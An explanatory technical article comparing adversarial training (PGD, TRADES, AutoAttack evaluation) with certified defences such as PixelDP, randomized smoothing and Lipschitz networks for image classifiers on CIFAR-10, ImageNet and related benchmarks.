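Under L-infinity, each value has its own limit, so the best step moves every value by the full amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. Under L2, one limit applies to all the values together, so the best step is the gradient scaled to the allowed length. Suppose a picture has only three values and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1, 0.02), which has an L2 length of 0.510.

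| | L-infinity step of size 0.1 | L2 step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, −1, 1) | (0.980, −0.196, 0.039) |
| Change to the picture | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | (0.098, −0.020, 0.004) |
| L2 length of the change | 0.173 | 0.1 |
| Approximate rise in loss | 0.062 | 0.051 |

The third value affects the loss 25 times less than the first. The L-infinity step moves both by the same amount, because moving the third value doesn't reduce how far the first can move. The L2 step moves the third value 25 times less than the first.

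Suppose that r is 0.15 and a second step has the same gradient. The L-infinity change grows to (0.2, −0.2, 0.2), and projection clips each entry separately, giving (0.15, −0.15, 0.15). The L2 change reaches a length of 0.2, and projection shrinks every entry by a quarter, giving about (0.147, −0.029, 0.006).

The two kinds of training therefore use quite different pictures. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training tends to change nearly every value by up to 8/255. L2 training with a budget of 0.5 can change a few values by much more, but cannot change all of them by that much. Some robustness carries over, as Scionis and colleagues found in the two networks they tested, but Athalye and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited protection under other measures. Researchers have also tried training on several norms at once.

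### TRADES and the price of robustness

The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one in a method called TRADES. They began by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unattacked pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of pictures that it gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across.

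Reducing one part can increase the other. In an example from the same paper, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between consecutive stretches of length r. A classifier that matches these labels makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring stretch. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust error is 50%. The example is rather artificial, because the attacker's change also alters the true label, and researchers choose the usual image radii to avoid that.

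TRADES trains on both parts:

min over θ of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of D(f(x), f(x + v)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's full list of scores, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. The first term rewards correct labels on clean pictures. The second penalises any permitted change that moves the scores, and a larger 1/λ gives it more weight. The second term doesn't use the true label, so designers can also apply it to unlabelled pictures. PGD again searches for the worst v. D and its gradient are both zero at the clean picture, so TRADES has to start the search from the picture plus a little random noise.

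Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 using different weights, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at an L-infinity radius of 0.031.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5 points but raised accuracy under attack by only 6. On the easier MNIST digits, clean accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point over the whole range.

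With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry's network.

### Why there is no guarantee

Adversarial training could prove robustness on its training pictures if PGD always found the worst permitted change. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed why nobody should expect any practical method to do that. They studied networks of ReLUs, common units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that it is NP-complete in general to decide whether any input in one given region produces an output in another. Looking for an adversarial example within an L-infinity radius is a problem of this type.

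Their proof turns a famous hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle has a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and asks whether some assignment makes at least one condition true in every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

where each q is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The result is 1 if any condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the assignment solves the puzzle. A few extra ReLUs handle inputs between 0 and 1. A fast method that could always search such a network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows of one. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired some flaws in the proof and showed that the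 problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The difficulty comes from the number of cases. If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network becomes linear, so the search is easy. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The Reluplex program avoided checking most of them and could prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, far fewer than an ordinary image classifier has. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some networks are much easier to check, especially those trained for it.

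Mądry's team had some evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, and random restarts could easily miss them in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

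Even if the search during training were exact, a low worst-case loss on the training pictures would prove nothing about new ones. A designer would have to repeat the search for each new picture, and it would be just as hard.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients do not lead an attacker to adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. The obfuscated gradients in the broken defences of 2018 were a special case in which the masking came from the design of the defence. Training can also produce masking unintentionally.

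This happens most dramatically in training with one-step attacks. *SORA* (2026) describes how accuracy under PGD can drop to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under the one-step attack climbs rapidly. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. A one-step attack produces a narrow range of changes to the input, and the network can learn to handle only those.

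Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES can also cause masking. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using identical settings but different random seeds. One network kept 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another kept 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. These networks were trained with 1/λ = 3, and seven of ten runs at that setting showed signs of masking. None of ten did when the team raised 1/λ to 6, and all ten did when they lowered it to 1.

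Extreme confidence is another cause, because the gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the score for the correct label approaches 1, and eventually the computer rounds the gradient to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this effect in ordinary networks that were trained on voting data and had no defence designed to hide gradients.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

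- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks that don't use gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius does not make attacks more successful.
- Attacks with no size limit still fail on some pictures.

Mądry's team had tested for all of these, and Athalye's group concluded that their adversarial training did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

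### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most designers used to test their own defences with PGD, choosing the step size and number of steps themselves. A poor choice made a defence look stronger than it was. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack so that everybody could run the same test without tuning it. It combines four attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

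- A version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. This loss divides the correct label's lead over its rivals by a gap between other scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
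- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, so masking does not block it.

Using several different attacks matters because a single one can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 network had 81.3% accuracy on clean images, 79.7% under the first attack alone, and 40.2% under all four. Its gradients had almost entirely rounded to zero, and dividing its scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, was enough to make PGD effective again.

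Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. It gave lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13. Adversarial training held up fairly well. The accuracy of Mądry's network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, and that of the TRADES network from 56.4% to 53.1%. PGD still somewhat overestimates the robustness of recent models. For eleven ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher than under AutoAttack.

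RobustBench runs AutoAttack on each submitted network independently of its designers. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, the program warns that the result may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues added this warning after studying a network whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.4%. RobustBench also accepts results from outside researchers who design an attack for a particular network, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

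RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that solve an optimisation problem during each prediction, and networks that use randomness. The last rule excludes PixelDP and randomized smoothing, so readers cannot use the ranking to compare them with adversarial training. RobustBench also covers L2 much less than L-infinity. *VanillaBench* (2026) found 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in the L-infinity ranking and 20 in the L2 ranking, none of them newer than 2024.

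### What it costs

For each batch, ordinary training runs the network forwards once and then works backwards to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with seven steps takes eight passes per batch. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial training was typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

One-step attacks reduce the cost if the designer can prevent catastrophic overfitting. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods on the same network design, with no extra training data. Three of their CIFAR-10 results were:

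| Method | Training time | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic one-step training | 1,996 seconds | 37.3% |
| NuAT, an improved one-step method | 2,937 seconds | 50.1% |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 7,027 seconds | 50.5% |

NuAT also penalises inconsistent predictions around each picture, and it nearly matched PGD training in less than half the time. Another one-step method, ELLE, was less dependable. Over three runs, its accuracy under ten-step PGD averaged 50.7% and varied little, but its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run was evidently far less robust than its accuracy under PGD indicated.

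Testing also takes a lot of computation. AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries on each picture that it fails to make the network misclassify, but designers only need to run it when they evaluate a network. In use, an adversarially trained network classifies a picture in a single forward pass, like an undefended one, whereas PixelDP and randomized smoothing need hundreds of passes or more to certify a prediction.

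## What happened when the two defences were tested side by side?

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP against adversarial training in the paper that introduced it. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP and Mądry's network did about equally well under L2 attacks, while Mądry's network did clearly better under L-infinity attacks. The L2 result was notable in 2018 because Mądry's network was then the strongest defence without a proof. But Mądry's team had trained it only on L-infinity attacks. Later that year, other researchers trained a network on L2 attacks, and it was considerably more robust to them.

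### The networks and the attacks

Both defences used wide residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The network used for PixelDP had 28 layers and reached 95.5% accuracy on clean images without the defence. Lecuyer's team removed a preprocessing step that standardises each picture, because it makes the sensitivity depend on the picture. They added Gaussian noise after the first convolution and kept that layer's L2 sensitivity at or below 1.

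They set the amount of noise by choosing an L2 attack size L, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. A larger L means more noise and lower clean accuracy:

| Noise setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.5% | 77.5% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| L = 0.03 | 93.3% | not tested | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| L = 0.1 | 87.0% | 68.3% | 99.1% | 93.1% |
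| L = 0.3 | 70.9% | 57.7% | 98.2% | 79.6% |
| L = 1 | 44.3% | 37.7% | 11% | 28.2% |

At L = 0.1, Lecuyer's CIFAR-10 network had 87.0% clean accuracy, compared with 87.3% for Mądry's. The difference is well within chance, so neither network starts with an advantage. Lecuyer's team used the trained network that Mądry's lab had released publicly.

Lecuyer's team attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images. Their main attack was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that produces a wrong label. It minimises the squared length of the change plus a penalty for leaving the label correct, and uses a binary search to set the penalty's weight. The team ran nine rounds of that search with 100 gradient steps each. PixelDP's noise makes the gradient different every time, which could make an attack fail even where adversarial examples exist, so they averaged the gradient over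 20 fresh noise draws at every step.

They also ran PGD, averaging over 15 noise draws and repeating each attack from 15 random starts. PGD was slightly weaker than Carlini–Wagner in L2, so they reported the Carlini–Wagner results. For L-infinity, they used PGD with a step size of 0.003.

The team then checked for signs of gradient masking. Accuracy fell to zero when the changes were large enough, the gradient attack did much better than random sampling, and multi-step attacks beat single-step ones.

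### Level in L2, behind in L-infinity

Against L2 attacks up to a size of about 1.2, more than twice the usual test radius of 0.5, PixelDP matched Mądry's network or did slightly better. It did worse than Mądry's network against larger attacks. Both networks were far more robust than the undefended one.

The L-infinity results were quite different:

| L-infinity size of the attack | In units of 1/255 | PixelDP | Mądry's network |
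|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.06 | 15.3 | 0% | 22% |

The gap widened as the attacks grew. The usual radius of 8/255 lies between the two rows. Lecuyer's team had expected PixelDP to do worse here because they had set its noise for L2 changes, and an L-infinity change of 0.06 can have an L2 length of up to 3.3.

All these figures are empirical robust accuracies, so they can be compared directly. PixelDP's certificates cover much smaller changes. It could certify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.1. With the noise for L = 0.1, its formula cannot certify a radius above about 0.145, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. The tighter formula of Cohen and colleagues would raise that limit to about 0.97 with 100,000 copies, which is still less than 1.2. So for most of the range in which the two networks were level, neither network had a proof of robustness.

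On ImageNet, Lecuyer's team had no rival defence to compare with, so they compared PixelDP with an undefended Inception network. Under attacks of L2 size 0.5, the undefended network kept 11% accuracy, while the PixelDP version with L = 0.1 kept more than 60%. At size 1.5, the undefended network's accuracy fell to zero, while the L = 0.1 version kept 30% and the noisier L = 0.3 version kept more than 39%.

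### PixelDP against a certified L-infinity defence

Lecuyer's team also compared PixelDP with a certified defence by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which trains networks to be provably robust to L-infinity attacks. Each training step requires solving a constrained optimisation problem, which limited the method to small networks. The largest network Wong and Kolter had released, for SVHN, had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. PixelDP used its much larger residual network with L = 0.1.

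| Attack on SVHN | PixelDP | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 79.6% |
| L2, size 0.5 | 55% | 17% |
| L-infinity, size 0.015 (3.8/255) | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| L-infinity, size 0.03 (7.7/255) | 22.8% | 32.7% |

PixelDP was more accurate under L-infinity attacks of size up to about 0.015, and Wong and Kolter's network was more accurate under larger ones. The exact crossover is uncertain because, with 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 1.7-point difference at 0.015 could easily be chance, but the 9.9-point difference at 0.03 is too large for that to be likely.

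PixelDP's lead under small attacks comes largely from its higher clean accuracy, which Lecuyer and colleagues attribute to its larger network. The test therefore compares the networks that researchers could train with each method in 2018, and doesn't separate the effect of the defence from that of network size.

Each defence was well ahead in certified accuracy under its own norm. Wong and Kolter's defence certified 59.3% of SVHN images at an L-infinity radius of 0.01. PixelDP reached a similar certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.1. This guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.1/√3072, or about 0.0018, which is less than half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Conversely, an L-infinity certificate of 0.01 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.01, a tenth of PixelDP's.

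### Answering only when the certificate holds

Some applications don't need an answer for every picture, because a person can deal with the uncertain ones. For these, PixelDP can be set to answer only when it can certify the prediction at some minimum radius. With a minimum L2 radius of 0.05, it answered on just over 60% of CIFAR-10 images, and 93.9% of those answers were right. Under L2 attacks of up to 1.1, its answers were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the predictions of Mądry's network. Raising the minimum radius to 0.1 gave fewer but more accurate answers. PixelDP's answers were also more accurate under L-infinity attacks, although it was less accurate than Mądry's network under those attacks when it had to answer on every picture.

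The certificate gives a guarantee against small attacks. If an attacker moves a picture by at most 0.05 and PixelDP certifies the attacked picture at 0.05, the original lies within the certified region and must get the same label, so the attacker has not changed the answer. But an attack of size 1.1 is 22 times the certified radius, so the accuracy at that size is only an empirical result. Lecuyer's team had adapted their attack to the noise but not to the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for pictures whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label, because PixelDP would certify those.

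The comparison also favours PixelDP because Mądry's network labelled every picture, including the difficult ones that PixelDP skipped. Most classifiers are more accurate when predictions with close scores are excluded. A fairer test would also have excluded the 40% of pictures on which Mądry's network was least confident. The experiment supports using certificates as a filter, but it doesn't show whether they work better than a simple confidence threshold.

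### Training and prediction costs

PixelDP adds almost no training time. On the team's GPU, a CIFAR-10 training step took 0.65 seconds for the undefended network and at most 0.66 seconds with PixelDP, an increase of 1.5%. Mądry's training is several times slower than ordinary training because it has to attack every batch before training on it.

PixelDP takes more computation at prediction time than adversarial training. One noisy run took 0.01 seconds per picture, ten took 0.02, 100 took 0.13 and 1,000 took 1.23. A certificate typically needed about 300 runs, which took 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run. About 25 runs are enough if the user only wants the label, and they take about three times as long as one. Several processors can share the runs because they are independent, but the total amount of computation stays the same. Adversarial training adds computation only once,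 during training, while PixelDP needs extra runs for every picture, so adversarial training takes less computation overall if the network classifies enough pictures.

### How much of the comparison holds up?

The comparison's main weakness is in the L2 test, where Lecuyer's team compared PixelDP, which was built for L2 attacks, with a network trained on L-infinity attacks. The two performed equally well, so we don't know how PixelDP would compare with a network trained on L2 attacks.

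Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, trained such a network. They first designed an L2 attack fast enough to use in training. At each step, the attack moves in the direction of the gradient and then rescales the whole change to a set length. It reduces that length by 5% if the picture already fools the network and increases it by 5% otherwise. This avoids the Carlini–Wagner search for a penalty weight. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps of the new attack found changes about as small as Carlini–Wagner did with roughly 36,000 gradient computations.

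The researchers trained a 28-layer wide residual network, the same basic design as PixelDP's, for 200 epochs on ordinary pictures and then 30 more on pictures that attacks had changed by an L2 distance of up to 1. They counted a picture as robust only if three attacks all failed on it, including Carlini–Wagner with up to 10,000 steps in each of nine rounds.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | L2 size 0.5 | L2 size 1.0 |
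|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's network, trained on L-infinity attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| Rony and colleagues, trained on L2 attacks | 89.0% | 67.6% | 39.9% |

The L2-trained network was 11.5 points more accurate than Mądry's at attack size 0.5 and 15.5 points more accurate at 1.0. Its clean accuracy was also slightly better. PixelDP had matched Mądry's network at both sizes, so it would probably have trailed the L2-trained network by a similar amount. This is an inference from two separate experiments, because neither team tested both PixelDP and the L2-trained network under the same attacks.

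Lecuyer's team also used few attacks, and fairly short ones. A shorter attack makes a network look somewhat more robust than it is. On the undefended network, Rony's team found changes averaging 0.173 in length when they limited Carlini–Wagner to 100 steps, and 0.154 when they ran it in full. This problem affects both networks in the 2018 comparison, but PixelDP's results have a further source of error, because averaging over 20 draws of its noise gives only a rough gradient. More draws might have lowered PixelDP's results without affecting Mądry's.

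The L-infinity result is more reliable. The 8-point gap at 0.01 is about four times its standard error, and PixelDP's accuracy at 0.06 was already 0%, so a stronger attack could not lower it. Mądry's network also lost only three points when Croce and Hein later tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. But Lecuyer's team had set PixelDP's noise for L2, so the result does not rule out a better privacy-based defence designed for L-infinity.

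The paper's claim that PixelDP defends as well as the best uncertified defence no longer holds for L2 attacks. The results still support a weaker claim, that training with noise alone, without attacked images, gave about as much L2 robustness as training on L-infinity attacks and used a small fraction of the compute. The compute measurements and the first ImageNet certificates also still hold, because they don't depend on which defence PixelDP is compared with.

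### A second comparison, with the opposite result in L-infinity

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, repeated the comparison with a simpler defence. They added noise directly to the picture during training and prediction, and measured the accuracy of the noisy network itself, whereas PixelDP averages many noisy runs before choosing a label. They compared this defence with Mądry's adversarial training, again using a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Their attacks averaged across 80 noise draws per step. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.16 or 0.25, and the PGD attack had an L-infinity radius of 0.03.

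| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.16 | 87.6% | 56.6% | 51.2% |
| Laplace noise, 0.16 | 89.1% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.25 | 82.4% | 58.7% | 48.9% |
| Laplace noise, 0.25 | 84.6% | 58.9% | 47.9% |

Here noise beat adversarial training in both norms, and by more than 10 points in L-infinity, where PixelDP had clearly lost. The L-infinity figures are hard to accept, though, because the same paper's undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Rony's team had reduced an undefended network of the same design to 0.1% with an L2 attack of size 0.5. The PGD attack in Pinot's experiment was probably too weak to separate good defences from bad ones. Pinot and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging over many more noise draws would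 make their results less favourable.

Their theory gives a guarantee for the network's overall accuracy, using the Rényi divergence that Li and colleagues had applied to certificates. If ρ is the largest divergence that a permitted change can cause between the network's output distributions, then

drop in accuracy ≤ 1 − e^(−ρ) · E[e^(−H)]

H is the entropy of the network's output, which is zero if the network always gives the same label and larger if the noise makes the label vary. For Gaussian noise on the pixels, ρ is at least r²/(2σ²) for an L2 radius r. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, that is 2, so the bound allows a drop of at least 86 points even if H is zero. The network's clean accuracy is only 82.4%, so the bound guarantees nothing at this radius. An L-infinity change of 0.03 can have an L2 length of 1.66, which raises ρ to about 22. The noisy networks therefore had no useful guarantee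 against the attacks in the table, and neither did Mądry's.

### Privacy for the training data as well

Two later projects built on PixelDP but did not compare their methods with adversarial training. They mainly aimed to build a single network that both protects its training data and resists attacks, so they compared it mostly with other privately trained networks.

The first was SecureSGD, which Phan, Vu and colleagues presented in *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (2019). It uses a noise formula that allows ε above 1, and puts more noise on the hidden units whose values affect the loss most. SecureSGD adds this uneven noise to the first hidden layer, although Wu and colleagues describe it as part of the gradient. The gradients get ordinary uniform noise for privacy.

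On CIFAR-10, with a small network of three convolutional layers, the new noise raised PixelDP's certified accuracy by an average of 8.6% under L-infinity attacks. On MNIST, the gain was 4.2% for attacks of up to 0.15 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. When the team added private training, SecureSGD's accuracy under attack was 3.8% higher than that of ordinary DP-SGD. "MadryEtAl" in their results refers to the PGD attack. The team did not include an adversarially trained network in the comparison.

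Phan, Thai and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, went further with StoBatch, which combines privacy noise with adversarial training. StoBatch adds noise to the pictures and the first hidden layer. It generates the attacked pictures from the noisy ones, so the attack never uses the private originals. Each training step uses several attack methods and a randomly chosen attack size. The team trained with 200-step attacks on CIFAR-10 and tested with attacks of up to 2,000 steps. On one network this would have taken more than 30 days with their original procedure, but spreading the work over several GPUs cut it to about three days.

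| Average over all attack sizes and step counts | StoBatch | SecureSGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | 45.3% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack | 29.8% | 9.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy | 28.3% | 8.7% |

After rescaling pixel values from the team's −1 to 1 range, the attack sizes ranged from 0.025 to 0.25 in L-infinity, or about 6/255 to 64/255. These averages are surprisingly high, given that Mądry's network was down to 22% in Lecuyer's test at 0.06, a quarter of the largest size here. In a related CIFAR-10 test, StoBatch lost only 4.8 points on average when the attack became ten times larger. Athalye and colleagues list that pattern among their warning signs of gradient masking, because a much larger attack should succeed much more often. StoBatch may have been more robust than SecureSGD, but these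 tests are weak evidence of how robust it was.

On MNIST, plain PixelDP had higher certified accuracy than StoBatch for attacks of up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, but StoBatch did better from 0.15. The team said PixelDP led on the smaller attacks because it does not have to protect the training data. They left out methods that combine adversarial training with smoothing because adversarial training can reveal information about the training pictures and may not work directly with private training. That is reasonable for a study of private networks, but it means the results can't show whether a privacy-based defence is more robust than adversarial training when the training data need no protection.

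Wu and colleagues later concluded that the complicated training in both projects was unnecessary. Their simpler method also allows adversarial training, with attacks aimed at the smoothed classifier, so a designer can combine noise and attacked pictures in one network without adding components.

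## Which kind of defence leads under L2 attacks today?

Adversarially trained networks still have the higher scores on CIFAR-10 at the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Scionis and colleagues tested an L2-trained network with a modest design, and it kept 77.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best certified accuracies in a 2025 comparison are about 63%. AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and certification gives a lower bound, so some of the gap may come from looseness in the proof. Certified defences have improved a great deal since PixelDP, partly because their designers adopted adversarial training.

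### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy pictures, so it learned to cope only with random changes. In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues added adversarial training in their SmoothAdv method. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) explains that SmoothAdv's training attacks target the smoothed classifier. This matters because an attacker has to change the majority vote, and a change that fools the network on a clean picture may hardly affect its votes on noisy copies.

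Votes change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient for PGD. SmoothAdv therefore averages the base classifier's scores over several noisy copies of a picture and searches for the change, within an L2 limit, that most increases the loss of that average. It then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the attacked picture.

Cohen's certificate formula holds for any base classifier, so bad training can lower the vote shares but cannot make a certificate false. In the figures that Hedayatnia and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 43.0% for Cohen's method and 63.4% for SmoothAdv.

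### Removing the noise before classifying

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, a 2022 paper from a group led by Nicholas Carlini, avoids the special training that smoothing normally requires by putting a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by removing Gaussian noise. During training, such a model sees pictures of the form

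√a · x + √(1 − a) · z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. Smoothing produces x + σz instead. Dividing the first expression by √a shows that the two match when σ² = (1 − a)/a. The method finds the noise level at which this holds, multiplies the noisy picture by √a, and has the diffusion model estimate the noise and subtract it. The classifier then labels the cleaned picture and casts its vote. The diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so Cohen's radius still applies.

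Diffusion models usually remove noise in many small steps. Carlini's group used a single step, because many steps are slow and their errors accumulate. The cleaned image still differs from the original image x. If the noisy image is x + σz and the model estimates z as z′, the cleaned image is x + σ(z − z′), so the same estimation error changes the image more when σ is larger.

Fine-tuning the classifier on cleaned pictures helps it cope with these errors. With ResNet-110, a common network design, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.2% to 57.0%. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used gradients to adjust the noise so that the cleaned picture misled the classifier as much as possible. Training on these pictures raised certified accuracy to 62.8%. Both of the best results at this radius therefore come from methods that combine noise with a form of adversarial training.

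A stronger classifier also helps. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, put the same diffusion model in front of a vision transformer with 87 million parameters. It reached 57.0% without any fine-tuning. They also measured how the choice of noise level affects certified accuracy:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
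| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

The zeros arise because 10,000 noisy copies cap the radius at about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25.

Sun and colleagues used a second smoothed network to choose σ for each picture. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the method certifies it as well and reports the smaller of the two radii. After fine-tuning, the method certified 8.8% of pictures at radius 1.75, compared with 7.3% for the untuned classifier at σ = 1.0. But at radius 0.5 it certified 45.3%, compared with 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25. A designer who cares about one radius may do better with fixed noise.

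### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Lipschitz networks need no noise. A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the picture by an L2 distance s never moves its list of scores by more than L · s. In the terms used for PixelDP, L is an upper limit on the L2 sensitivity of the whole network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate:

r = (top score − runner-up's score) / (√2 · L)

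The √2 comes from the worst case. When the list of scores moves by a distance t, the lead shrinks most if the top score falls by t/√2 and the runner-up rises by t/√2, which reduces the lead by √2 · t. With L = 1, a lead of 0.71 certifies a radius of 0.5. The calculation takes one run of the network, and the result holds with certainty. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not increase the certified radius, because it also multiplies L by ten. *LiST* (2026) uses this equivalence to treat the temperature, a common training setting that divides the scores, as a change in L.

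A useful value for L is hard to find. Calculating the smallest valid L is NP-hard, and multiplying the constants of the layers, as with PixelDP's sensitivities, gives a safe limit that is usually far too large. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reports a product of about 23 billion for an ordinary ResNet-110, but estimates that the scores' actual rate of change near test pictures was 235. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small constant, the two figures were 37 and 22.

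Designers get tight limits with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, so no layer stretches a change and the product stays at 1. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced the computation by making every training update a small rotation and approximating the rotation with a few matrix multiplications. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the features by one position. They proved that, if the picture wraps around at its edges, a shift, possibly with a change of sign, is the only single-channel convolution that preserves all distances.

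Their networks have one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.0 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Accuracy was still rising as the networks grew. In 2025, before this result, Cullen and colleagues described Lipschitz methods as up to ten times faster than smoothing but often limited to smaller certificates.

### The scores at matching radii

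Hedayatnia and colleagues list each smoothing method's best certified accuracy at each radius. Designers can choose a different noise level for each radius, so clean accuracy may differ between the two halves of a row.

| Certified defence on CIFAR-10 | Certified at 0.5 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 43.0% | 75.0% | 22.0% | 66.0% |
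| SmoothAdv | 63.4% | 80.1% | 39.6% | 62.2% |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned | 57.0% | 79.0% | 42.8% | 72.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62.8% | 75.2% | 46.6% | 75.2% |

The certified accuracies in the last row come from 500 test images, so their standard error is about 2.2 points. The difference between 62.8% and 63.4% could therefore easily be due to chance.

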